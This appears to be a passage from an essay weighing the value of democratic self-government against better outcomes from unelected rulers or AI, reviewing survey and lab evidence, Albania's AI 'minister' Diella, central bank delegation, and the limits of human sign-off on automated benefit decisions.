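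These estimates are also extrapolations. The incomes in the descriptions ranged only from 0.8 to 1.25 times the average, so no American respondent was shown more than $7,500 a month, yet Americans are estimated to need about $19,000 to accept the trade. The calculation assumes that each extra dollar has the same effect. If money matters less to people the more they have, as Adserà and colleagues suggest, the true figure is higher. But it could be lower if respondents gave little thought to a 10 per cent difference in a hypothetical salary when they would take a tripling very seriously.

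Another problem with dividing by the effect of income is that everything else looks expensive if respondents hardly react to income. About 40 per cent of the French respondents seemed to dislike living in a richer country, even when they would be richer themselves. Since few people turn down pay rises in real life, these respondents may have taken high incomes as a sign of something unpleasant, or they may not have been reading carefully. The result also depends on how the question is asked. When people chose between societies, free elections raised a society's chance of being picked by 40 percentage points or more, while doubling a person's income raised it by only about 10. Dividing one by the other gives a price of roughly 400 to 500 per cent, about twice what the ratings give.

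So the exact figures aren't very reliable, but the order of importance probably is. Free elections mattered most in all three countries, although public health came close in France. Adserà and colleagues also used each person's answers to predict how many would give up elections for other benefits. They predicted that about three-quarters would choose the democracy if the two societies were otherwise the same. If only incomes changed, a majority would choose the society without elections only if everyone's income there rose by about 400 per cent for respondents in Brazil and France, and 500 per cent for those in the United States.

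A slight majority of the French preferred the non-democracy, even without any extra income, if it had public health care and rewarded effort and the democracy did neither. This is probably because they value those two goods together at about 255 per cent of income and elections at 236, as the table shows. Brazilians and Americans still preferred the democracy. It lost its majority in Brazil only when the non-democracy was also more equal and three times as rich, and in the United States only when the non-democracy was also more equal and four times as rich. A better ruler would presumably offer public health care and rewards for effort as well as money, so the French result is more relevant to the better-ruler case than the amount of extra income people would accept in place of elections.

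These findings probably reflect distrust of rulers more than attachment to self-government for its own sake. The survey said only that a society had "no free elections to choose the national government", so respondents could assume that it also had censors and secret police. Adserà and colleagues argue that people's assumptions about the other features in the survey, such as health care, make little difference to the result. But those features didn't include freedom of the press or protection from arrest. Someone who wanted three times her income to live without elections might want much less if she were sure that nobody would arrest her. It would be hard to test this in a survey, because respondents would have to believe that the ruler was benevolent. National identity had little to do with the answers, since nothing suggested that the rulers were foreign.

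### Paying to decide for oneself

In the laboratory, people can pay for control with real money. *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) let participants bet either on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. According to an earlier version of the paper (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2012), the participants, mostly students at the University of Delaware, had 15 seconds to look at each of their own ten questions and each of their partner's, and estimated the chance that each would be answered correctly. They then made ten choices between $20 if they got one question right and $20 if their partner got a different one right. They saw their own estimates but not the questions while choosing, and took the quiz afterwards.

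The estimates matter because people overrate themselves. A woman who thinks she has a 70 per cent chance and her partner has 60 is right to bet on herself, given what she believes, even if she is overconfident. But if she thinks her own chance is 50 per cent and her partner's is 60, a bet on herself is worth $10 on average and a bet on him is worth $12, so by her own estimate she gives up $2 if she bets on herself.

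Participants bet on themselves in 64.9 per cent of the choices. Given their own estimates, they would have done so in 56.4 per cent if they had wanted only to make as much money as possible. Owens and colleagues calculate that the average participant would give up 8 to 15 per cent of her expected earnings from the bets.

But this average doesn't describe a typical participant. In the earlier version's analysis, the most common amount participants would pay to bet on themselves was zero. A little over a quarter would pay something, and some would pay to avoid betting on themselves. People know more about their own abilities than about a stranger's, so the researchers also tested whether participants were simply avoiding the unknown. They gave some participants extra information, such as the partner's score on a previous quiz and how many people had answered the question correctly before. This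 made little difference, so uncertainty about the partner probably isn't the main explanation.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, studied something closer to a real decision than a bet on a quiz answer. In their experiment, a participant could keep the right to make a choice that affected her and a partner, or hand it over to the partner. Each option gave her some chance of winning money. The researchers separately offered her the same chances as plain lotteries, in which nobody made the choice, and measured how much she valued each one. Most participants kept the right even though the lottery from handing it over was worth more to them, so they must have valued the right itself.

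*Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* suggests that a preference for authorship can explain such results. It also describes research in which people refused to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did, unless they were allowed to influence the prediction slightly. If voters are like this, a country that would never accept the legislative algorithm might accept it gladly once citizens could adjust each tax rate by a fraction of a per cent. This might preserve some authorship with little loss in outcomes. But if such a small adjustment satisfies voters, they may want to feel involved, which doesn't require having much effect on anything.

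### Why private control isn't self-government

Unlike a participant who bets on herself, a voter almost never decides the matter alone. If people will make sacrifices to control their own fate, democracy doesn't give them that control, because their fate depends mostly on other voters. Someone who hates relying on a quiz partner may also dislike relying on an electorate of 150 million, and might prefer a ruler who taxed her lightly and left her alone.

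In the experiment by Bartling and colleagues, whoever held the right to decide also decided for somebody else. The results help to explain why generals and prime ministers hold on to office at least as well as they explain why citizens want the vote. Citizens who vote together do have power over others, but Kapelner's worry was that such power is not part of anyone's autonomy.

Some experiments have given decisions to small teams, which is a step closer to self-government. Teams that reach decisions smoothly value the right to decide much less than individuals do, and often hardly at all, while teams that quarrel value it very highly. This is somewhat at odds with Lovett and Zuehl's view that people who tend to agree are the best placed to author things together, since one would expect such people to be the keenest to keep deciding. Perhaps members of a quarrelling team have argued so hard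 for their own view that they can't bear to let an outsider settle the matter, in which case they are attached to winning rather than to joint authorship.

The laboratory figure of 8 to 15 per cent is close to the highest value in the worked example only by coincidence. The student gave up only her own money, part of a possible $20, in an experiment lasting about 80 minutes, whereas a citizen who refuses a better ruler gives up a share of her income every year and commits everyone else to doing the same.

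### Having a say and being satisfied

Another approach is to see whether people are more satisfied with their lives when they have more say in how they are governed. Economists call the satisfaction people get from how a decision is made, apart from its results, "procedural utility". Switzerland is a good place to look for it because its 26 cantons share a national government but differ in how easily citizens can force a vote on a law or propose one of their own.

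In *Happiness, Economy and Institutions* (2000), Frey and Stutzer used interviews with about 6,000 Swiss residents and found that people in cantons with more direct democracy were more satisfied with their lives. They thought this was partly because policies in those cantons were closer to what voters wanted, and partly because people valued taking part.

To test whether people benefit from direct democracy only through its results or also through taking part, Frey and Stutzer compared Swiss citizens with foreigners living in the same cantons. Foreigners use the same roads and schools as citizens but can't vote in the canton's referendums. If direct democracy helped only by improving these services, both groups should benefit about equally. Citizens gained more, and Frey and Stutzer attributed the difference to procedural utility.

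This comparison is ingenious because it nearly holds results fixed while varying who takes part. But it assumes that policies that are good for citizens are equally good for foreigners. Swiss voters have used referendums to restrict immigration, and in some towns they used to vote on whether particular foreigners could become citizens. Foreigners might well benefit less from direct democracy than Swiss citizens do because of what those citizens vote for.

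Language is a more serious problem, because German-speaking cantons tend to have more direct democracy than French-speaking ones, and the two groups may also differ in how satisfied they are or how readily they say so. In *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited*, Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues (2008) used new data from the Swiss Household Panel and took account of language. They found no robust relationship between direct democracy and life satisfaction, either overall or among German or French speakers separately. Every canton has a good deal of direct democracy by the standards of other countries, so the differences between cantons may be too small to show up in people's happiness, but the earlier finding is now weak evidence for a relationship.

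The political scientist Isabelle Stadelmann-Steffen told Swissinfo that the effect on everyday happiness also disappears after controlling for how satisfied people are with democracy. She thinks direct democracy may well affect how people see their political system, but that politics matters too little to most of them to affect their personal lives. She may be right, but this test seems unfair to Frey and Stutzer. If having a say makes people happier, it presumably does so by making them more satisfied with how they are governed. Comparing only people who are equally satisfied with democracy would hide that effect.

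More favourable evidence comes from *Distaste for Centralization* (Flèche 2015), which examines Swiss reforms that took powers away from local government. People's life satisfaction fell as a result, which Flèche considers consistent with procedural utility. A reform doesn't change the language people speak, so her result avoids the main objection to the earlier study. Still, centralisation can change services and taxes as well as who decides. The people affected also kept the vote but had a smaller share in a larger decision, which suggests that the number of people sharing a decision matters more than Lovett and Zuehl allow.

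The Swiss studies come closest to measuring attachment to authorship, because they compare people who all live under elected governments in one country. But they don't show that anyone has this attachment, since voters in the country with the faulty software would be just as satisfied.

### Nations and their living standards

Voters considering independence sometimes face a version of this choice. Before Scotland's 2014 referendum, the Scottish Social Attitudes survey asked people whether they would support independence if it made them £500 a year better off, and whether they would if it made them £500 a year worse off. Most supported it in the first case, but only a minority did in the second. So a gain or loss of less than £10 a week seemed to decide whether a good many Scots wanted their own state.

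The £500 question measures national identity and expectations about the economy, and very little of how much people value authorship, so it doesn't show that Scots care far less about governing themselves than Americans do. Scotland already had its own parliament and elected members of the British one, and its people would have gone on voting whichever way the referendum went. They were choosing whether to govern themselves as Scots or as part of the British people. Someone who feels both Scottish and British may reasonably let £500 decide that, and still refuse to live under a dictator for any sum. Respondents may also have taken the £500 as a sign of how well an independent Scotland would do in general.

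Greenland runs most of its own affairs, but Denmark controls its defence and foreign policy and pays it a large annual grant. In a January 2025 poll by Verian for the newspapers *Berlingske* and *Sermitsiaq*, more Greenlanders favoured independence than opposed it, but many didn't want it if their living standards would suffer. The question didn't specify how much living standards would fall, which makes the answers harder to interpret, since one person may have pictured a slightly smaller pension and another a closed hospital.

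The same poll asked Greenlanders about joining the United States, whose president had been talking about acquiring the island. An overwhelming majority opposed it. America's wealth evidently wasn't reason enough to join, perhaps because they liked their Danish health care or didn't trust Washington. The two answers suggest that many Greenlanders would trade some independence for prosperity, but only with a partner they knew.

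Tokelau, a New Zealand territory of three Pacific atolls with about 1,500 people, voted in 2006 and again in 2007 on whether to become self-governing in free association with New Zealand. A majority said yes each time, but the rules required two-thirds, and both proposals fell short, the second only narrowly. These results are very weak evidence that people will turn down self-government for money, even though New Zealand pays for most of what Tokelau's government does. Most voters wanted the change, and New Zealand had promised to go on supporting the islands and to let the islanders keep their citizenship. The minority who voted no may have doubted that promise, or seen little to gain because Tokelau's villages already ran most of their own affairs.

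### The cost of leaving the European Union

British voters have come closest to accepting a large economic loss for self-government. In 2017, the year after the referendum on leaving the European Union, the polling company YouGov asked Leave voters whether significant damage to the economy would be a price worth paying. Most said it would, but fewer than half said the same about losing their own job or a family member losing theirs.

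The gap between those answers matters more than either answer alone. Damage to the economy means damage to somebody's job, and some Leave voters were apparently more willing to risk a stranger's job than their own. This is a measurable case of voters sacrificing other people's welfare. The question was also easy to say yes to, because many Leave voters didn't expect any damage.

Most economists who have studied it now think that leaving the European Union has made Britain poorer than it would otherwise have been, usually by several per cent of national income. Nobody can observe what would have happened had Britain stayed, so the estimates depend on which countries economists compare it with and how they allow for the pandemic. A loss of several per cent is within the range of values in the worked example. If every Leave voter had expected this loss and had voted purely for self-government,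 the referendum would be a real example of people choosing to give up that much income for it.

But we can't treat it as one, because people disagree about whether Britain governs itself more than it did before. Leavers point out that Parliament now makes laws that used to come from Brussels, and that British voters can remove the people who make them. Remainers answer that Britain elected members of the European Parliament and its ministers helped to make European law. Many British firms now have to follow that law to sell to Europe, and Britain has no vote on it. Both arguments have some merit, and which is stronger may depend on the industry, such as fishing or chemicals. Many Leave voters also wanted less immigration or disliked European institutions. The poll answers mix attachment to authorship with national identity and distrust of rulers in Brussels, and nobody can tell how much each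 contributes.

### Seats in parliament for an algorithm

In 2021, IE University in Spain ran the best-known survey on replacing politicians with AI, which Lechterman cites. It asked about giving only some seats in parliament to an algorithm. Elections would have continued, and human members could presumably have outvoted the algorithm. The results therefore do not show that people attach little value to self-government. A person could support the proposal and still be among the large majority in the study by Adserà and colleagues who preferred to live in a country with free elections.

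Support was much higher in China than in Britain, which fits this reading. People in China don't choose their national government in free elections, so a Chinese respondent who would rather have an algorithm than an official only has to think the algorithm would do a better job. A Briton who says the same also gives up a representative she could have voted out. So the survey mostly measures distrust of politicians. It also predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of 2022, and few respondents had ever used what they were being asked about. People who have since spent years asking chatbots for advice might now trust an algorithm with a seat in parliament more, or much less.

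### Why a price doesn't settle the matter

Even if a perfect survey found that people would give up a fifth of their income to keep governing themselves, certain that an unelected ruler would be just, this wouldn't answer the charge of fetishism. A fetishist would also give up a lot, as a miser gives up nearly everything for his coins. If people would accept little money to give up self-government, that wouldn't prove the critic right either, since people in need sell things that matter very much to them. In the study by Adserà and colleagues, Brazilians would accept about $2,100 a month for the loss of free elections and Americans about $13,200, after adjusting for local prices. Brazilians are poorer, so each extra dollar does more for them, and the gap doesn't show that elections are worth six times as much to an American.

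The price a person names also depends on what she believes at the time. If a Frenchwoman demands three times her income because she imagines secret police, then learns there won't be any, she has a reason to ask for less. All the respondents already lived in democracies, so their prices may also reflect habit, as the answers about leaving the experience machine seemed to.

When two ways of asking the same people give prices that differ by a factor of two, we have no obvious way to tell which is right. The most we can do is give people better conditions for answering. They could hear what the ruler would do and who would die otherwise, spend a few weekends arguing about it, and learn that they would have to pay the amount they named. Their answers would then deserve more weight, but they could still be wrong, as people can be about what a career or a marriage is worth to them.

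Owens and colleagues notice the same difficulty on a small scale. A participant who loses money because she overrates her own ability is plainly worse off, and would agree if someone showed her the figures. But if she bets on herself while thinking her partner is more likely to be right, it isn't clear that she is worse off. She may have got what she paid for, or she may look back and wish she had taken the better bet. The experiment can't distinguish these cases, because her choice would be the same in both.

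## Which decisions a people must keep, and when human sign-off is empty

People who would refuse to hand all their laws to a better ruler don't usually want to decide everything themselves. Self-governing countries leave interest rates to central banks, trials to judges and the safety of medicines to expert agencies, and hardly anyone thinks this ends their self-government. Governments that use AI also mostly give it individual tasks, so a people seldom has to choose between keeping every decision and giving them all up. A defender of self-government therefore has to say which decisions a people must keep. If she insists on all of them, the charge of fetishism becomes much harder to answer.

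### When delegation is still self-government

A family that hires a builder to add a kitchen can reasonably think of the kitchen as their own work, although they laid none of the bricks. They told him what they wanted. When he said a wall had to stay, he explained why, and a neighbour who knew about buildings could tell them whether to believe him. They could also have fired him. If he had built a garage instead, refused to explain himself and held a contract they could never end, the result would not have been their work.

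A people can likewise delegate a decision and still govern itself if it passes three tests:

1. The people set the aims.
2. The people can follow the reasons for what the delegate decides.
3. The people can take the power back.

Setting the aims matters because people are authors of a result only if their intentions shape it. They needn't choose the means, since on Lovett and Zuehl's view voters can be joint authors of economic growth without knowing which policies caused it. But if nobody can follow the reasons for a decision, nobody can tell whether it serves the people's aims or someone else's. It may be enough for a few economists, journalists and opposition politicians to follow the reasons, as long as they can explain what they find and don't all work for the body they are checking.

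The voters who abdicated to Landru might find that they need more than a legal right to take power back. If a country has dismissed everyone else who knows how to do an agency's work, it can still depend on the agency after repealing the law that created it.

### An independent central bank

The Bank of England does well on all three tests. The government sets the Bank's target of 2 per cent inflation, and a committee of nine chooses the interest rate. The committee publishes its votes and minutes. If inflation is more than one percentage point away from the target, the governor has to write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why. This rule applied in October 2022, when inflation reached 11.1 per cent. Parliament can change the law at any time, and in an emergency the government can give the Bank instructions for a limited time.

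Delegating interest rates to a central bank may even give people more say over inflation. Most voters want low inflation, but a government facing an election may be tempted to cut rates and leave the consequences to the next government. Similarly, a smoker who gives her cigarettes to a friend has more say over how much she smokes, because the friend holds her to an intention she would otherwise abandon.

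However, a central bank with an inflation target may still choose whether to bring inflation down in one year or three, and that choice affects who gains and who loses. Raising interest rates quickly puts some people out of work and makes mortgages more expensive, while savers gain. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that independent agencies shouldn't make big choices of this kind. Probably no central bank can avoid them completely, and critics can fairly say that elected politicians should make more of them openly.

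Voters have less control over the European Central Bank. Its treaty requires it to keep prices stable, but the bank itself defined that as 2 per cent inflation. Changing the treaty requires the agreement of every member state, so one small country could stop a large majority of Europeans from taking the power back.

Making experts easier to dismiss doesn't always return power to the people either. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court overruled a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, reads this as an attempt to clarify who is responsible for what the government does. But voters also elect Congress, which can no longer protect these experts from dismissal when it gives them power.

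### Albania's AI minister

Albania has proposed going further in delegating decisions to AI. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use the government's website, and in September the prime minister, Edi Rama, made it a minister. According to The Journal's *Albania appoints 'corruption-free' AI-generated 'minister' to oversee public tenders*, Diella would make all decisions on public tenders, in which firms bid for government contracts.

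The case for this is easy to understand. The contracts are worth more than a billion dollars a year. International IDEA's *Albania* (2025) records that prosecutors indicted the deputy prime minister in October 2025, alleging that she had manipulated the tender for a €190 million tunnel project. A program has no relatives in the building trade to favour and cannot benefit from a bribe. Albania also wants to join the European Union, which has repeatedly criticised its public procurement.

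Someone who cares about self-government has her own reason to be interested in letting a program award public contracts. Suppose Albanians elect a parliament that requires contracts to go to the best bid, and an official sells them to his friends. The voters' intentions then have no effect on who gets the contracts. If a program awarded them to the best bid, as the law requires, voters would have more control over what their government did, even though fewer people took part in the decision.

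There is little sign that Diella has done this yet. A year after the appointment, the Spanish news agency EFE reported that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear (*Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción*, ABC Color, 2026). The head of the procurement agency had told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was "still in development" and that officials had only just finished writing the technical specifications. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told the German broadcaster DW there was no public evidence of an AI that made decisions by itself.

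The government keeps announcing further steps in its use of AI in procurement. In October 2026, the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026) quoted the economy minister as saying that this use would start that autumn. But *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* (2026), from the government's own Media and Information Agency, gives her target as autumn 2027. Kokonozi's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026), written for the public broadcaster, reported that on 17 November the government announced a second system, Gjoni, which would soon join Diella. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* describes more modest work than choosing winners. AI would analyse risks and prepare documents, and Diella would manage a virtual file for each business so that firms no longer had to collect papers for every bid. None of these reports names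 a contract that Diella has awarded.

Albanian prosecutors are investigating the agency that built and runs Diella. They accuse senior officials there of taking bribes to rig tenders for a criminal group. EFE found no indication that anyone had used Diella for this. Still, the investigation undermines the argument that a program can't be corrupt. The people who write its instructions can be corrupt, and an official who wanted a particular firm to win could change one scoring formula instead of bribing a dozen evaluators.

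Other critics think the appointment is mainly for show. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, told EFE that Diella was essentially a standard electronic service that the government had given a human face and a name. McGill International Review's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* calls the appointment a shortcut around the harder work of reform. The opposition has asked the Constitutional Court who would be responsible for Diella's decisions, since the government never named anyone legally responsible for them.

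Of the three tests, the plan does best on whether parliament sets the aims, since parliament could tell the system how to weigh price, quality and a firm's record. It is harder to say whether Albanians could follow the system's reasons. In 2025 AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* noted that the government hadn't published how the software would work. Rama now promises, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, that anyone with concerns will be able to check the process by hand. This would be a real improvement if a losing firm could see how the system had scored every bid and challenge mistakes in court. Taking power back from Diella should be easy for now, because it seems to have little, but would become harder if the ministries let their procurement staff go.

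### Dividing a decision into parts

Most subjects contain some questions that experts can answer and others that they can't, so it is too crude to divide decisions by subject, giving procurement to machines and leaving pensions to the people. Caputo mentions the American limit on fine particles in the air. Changing that number took regulators three years, during which they dealt with 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page introduction to the new rule. Scientists, perhaps with the help of AI, can estimate how many people will fall ill at each level of pollution, but they can't settle how much illness a country should accept, because disagreement about that is often deep in Valentini's sense.

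A people should keep the choice between competing values but can delegate most of the calculation. It should also keep the power to decide what to delegate, because if it loses that power, it can't take back any other decision, and an irreversible mistake can do far more harm than one that can be reversed.

The main difficulty is that choices about values are often hidden inside the calculation. Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* (*Philosophy of AI*, 2026) describes a system that a bank uses to decide who gets a loan. If the bank mostly wants to avoid people who won't repay, the system will also turn away some who would. Somebody has to decide which mistake is worse. A system that awarded disability benefits would raise the same question about paying people who don't qualify and refusing people who do, and an engineer might answer it by setting a threshold.

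Caputo thinks AI could help bring such choices into the open. He argues that governments need experts for complicated problems, but their expertise makes decisions hard for courts, legislators and the public to understand. Justice John Paul Stevens once admitted, in a case about emissions, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Caputo proposes that agencies keep a file on each AI system they use, recording its purpose, how they tested it and what they changed. Judges would defer to an agency only if it had audited its systems properly. Courts and Congress could also use AI to find the assumptions an agency's conclusion depends on.

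Using one AI system to explain another could make delegation much safer, and there is already a lot to check. American agencies have reported more than 3,600 uses of AI and class 445 of them as high-impact. But a legislator who needs the second system to understand the first still depends on machines. The second opinion is useful if the two systems are likely to make different mistakes, but she would still have to decide for herself how much illness to accept.

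Michael Livermore, a law professor, gives a different reason for keeping people involved. In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, published in The Regulatory Review, he argues that liberal democracies depend on friction, because officials who argue with their superiors and delay orders they think wrong make power hard to abuse. A program carries out whatever orders it receives. Livermore thinks procurement may be reasonable to automate in Albania, but that something could be lost even there. An official who gives a contract to his brother is corrupt, while one who steers some contracts to a newly settled community may be helping it join political life, and an algorithm may not be able to tell the two apart.

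Friction from officials is a good protection against tyrants, but it can also frustrate self-government. If voters elect a parliament to extend sick pay and officials who dislike the policy take four years to introduce it, the voters have less control over what happens. Livermore's argument therefore supports keeping people in posts where an abuse of power would be hard to undo, such as those in the police and the army, more strongly than it supports having people process tax returns.

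### Whether people owe one another human decisions

Susienka argues that some decisions should stay with people even if AI would make them correctly. When a court sends a man to prison for life, or an insurer refuses to pay for the treatment that would save him, he is owed a decision by someone who appreciates what it means for his life in particular. Susienka calls this "bearing the moral weight" of the decision. A machine can't do this, so a society that leaves such decisions to machines denies him a kind of respect that people owe one another. Those who hand the decision over also lose part of their own dignity, which includes taking responsibility for one another. She concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should decide which ones through discussion.

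Most of us would agree that a doctor who tells a patient nothing more can be done should understand what she is saying, and that a printed notice with the same information would be worse. But the patient also wants the diagnosis to be right. If a program found treatable tumours that doctors missed, few patients would choose a doctor who felt the gravity of the case but misdiagnosed it. A doctor could use the program's diagnosis and still sit down with the patient and take responsibility for what happens next.

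Accuracy and respect are harder to combine in court, where deciding is most of the judge's job. Suppose judges wrongly imprison 2 per cent of the people they sentence and a program would wrongly imprison 1 per cent. A prisoner in the extra 1 per cent is unlikely to feel that the judge's concern made up for the mistake. One answer is to let the person whose life is at stake choose. A defendant or claimant could ask for a human decision and accept the greater risk of a mistake without imposing that risk on anyone else. This works less well when the decision also matters to other people, such as the victim of a crime, who may want a human judge even if the defendant doesn't.

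The right to a human decision is different from self-government. A foreign judge could take moral responsibility for sentencing someone in a colony whose people had no say in its laws. And a self-governing people could choose to let a program handle parking fines without disrespecting anyone.

### The official who can only approve

The charge of fetishism is most convincing when a law requires a person to approve each automated decision but gives her no way to judge it. As Livermore says, isolated workers who click "approve" all day have only formal control.

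Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 disability claims a year. A program decides whether each claimant qualifies, and it is right 95 per cent of the time, so it makes 500 mistakes. The law requires an officer to sign every decision. She has six minutes for each case and sees the claimant's name and the program's answer, but not the reasons. The computer accepts only the program's answer, so all 500 mistakes go through with her signature.

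The signatures put a person's name on each form without changing any decision, and they take up time that officers could use to correct mistakes. At six minutes each, 10,000 signatures take 1,000 hours. In that time officers could have given 500 of the refused claimants a two-hour hearing. If 40 per cent of those refusals were wrong and the hearings put them right, 200 people would have received money they were entitled to.

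Now suppose the office lets the officer reverse decisions but still doesn't show her the reasons. She worries about signing everything, so she reverses 500 decisions that look odd to her. Since a claimant either qualifies or doesn't, reversing a right decision always makes it wrong. If *n* is the number of decisions she reverses and *q* is the share of them that were wrong, then:

change in the number of mistakes = *n* × (1 − 2*q*)

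A human reviewer leaves fewer mistakes only if more than half of the decisions she reverses were wrong, which is surprisingly hard to achieve when only one decision in twenty is wrong to begin with.

| What the officer does | Mistakes she corrects | Mistakes she adds | Mistakes in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Reverses 500 at random | 25 | 475 | 950 |
| Reverses 500, of which 30 per cent were wrong | 150 | 350 | 700 |
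| Reverses 500, of which 60 per cent were wrong | 300 | 200 | 400 |

An officer whose reversals are right 30 per cent of the time is six times better than chance at finding mistakes, but claimants would be better off without her review because most of her reversals are wrong. She could do much better if she had the claimant's medical records and an hour to read them.

Her signature doesn't give anyone authorship either. If she can't refuse, she has no influence over the decision, which would have been the same whoever signed it. If she reverses decisions at random, she changes the results, but they don't express any intention of hers or the voters' about who should receive benefits. She also doesn't bear the moral weight of the decisions in Susienka's sense, because she doesn't know what they mean for the claimants. Someone who defended this arrangement because "a human must decide" would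 be valuing a procedure that no longer has any of the features that made it worth having.

It is unfair to blame an officer for a decision she couldn't change, and doing so protects the managers who bought the program, even if her sign-off gives claimants someone to hold responsible. Kristaqi wants a named person to be legally accountable for Diella's decisions. That makes sense only if the person can inspect the system and stop it, rather than merely sign its letters.

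### How reviewers behave

Some real offices have come close to this one. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they could get. Staff could change the result, but according to research for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. They had little time, some worried about what their supervisors would say, and some thought the computer was more objective than they were. Reviewers should seldom change the decisions of a very accurate program, so a low figure alone doesn't prove that the review was empty. But this program relied on a short questionnaire, and it is hard to believe it was right about 99 people in 100.

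Susienka describes a similar drift with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will commit further crimes. Its makers didn't intend courts to settle cases by relying on it alone, but courts frequently have.

American judges who set bail disagree with programs much more often. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90 per cent of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information it didn't have.

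A more recent study, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), is more favourable to judges. It used a trial that randomly determined whether a judge saw a program's assessment of the defendant. Seeing the assessment didn't make decisions about cash bail more accurate, but automatically following the program's recommendations would generally have given worse results than leaving the decisions to the judge. The two studies looked at different programs in different places, so they don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that the only way to know whether human review helps is to measure it in the office concerned.

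Reviewers also tend to miss unfairness, even though they are often there to catch it. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. This may be because someone who sees one application at a time can't easily notice that the system turns down women more often than men. An auditor who looked at 10,000 decisions together would have a much better chance of noticing.

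*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments across many kinds of task. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Adding a person tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better. Most of the experiments did not take place in working government offices, but the result fits the arithmetic of the benefits office.

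Human review can catch a program's mistakes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a program gave risk scores to the staff who decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, and a fault made it show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that the staff were less likely to follow the program when its score was wrong. The staff also had the caller's account and the family's records, and they could overrule the program.

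### Authorship of the rule and of the case

The people in the example can still author the rule that says who qualifies for disability benefits, by electing a parliament that passes it, without deciding each case. It is better that they don't decide cases. If the whole country voted on whether one particular woman was too ill to work, she would have good reason to be frightened, and popular claimants would do better than unpopular ones with the same illness. Judges and officials apply the law to cases partly to prevent this. So when a program replaces the officer who decides her claim, the voters lose no authorship of that decision, because they never had any.

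The distinction is less clear when the rule is vague. Parliament might say that people qualify if their illness "seriously limits" their ability to work. Officials interpret those words as they decide cases, and a program would too. If it learned from old decisions that people with back pain are nearly always turned down, it would in effect add a rule that parliament never considered. An official can do this too, but thousands of officials will interpret the words differently and argue about it, while a single program would apply one interpretation to the whole country.

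So the people need more control over the program's general behaviour than over its individual decisions. Parliament could require the office to publish the program's criteria and how often the program makes each kind of mistake. It could also decide for itself how many wrong refusals it would accept to prevent one wrong payment. Under Caputo's proposal, if an update changed the program so much that it amounted to amending the rule, the agency would have to go through the same public process as for an amendment. A similar question helped end the Polish system. In 2018 the country's Constitutional Tribunal objected that a ministerial regulation, not an act of parliament, determined what data job centres collected for profiling, and the government then scrapped the system.

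There is still a reason for officers to decide some cases themselves, though not to sign all of them. The office could pick one claim in twenty at random and have an officer decide it from the full records without seeing the program's answer. If officers are right 90 per cent of the time and the program 95, this would cause about 25 extra mistakes a year, some of which the office could correct by comparing the two answers. But the public would learn where people and the program disagree, and the country would keep some officials who could do the work if it ever switched the program off.
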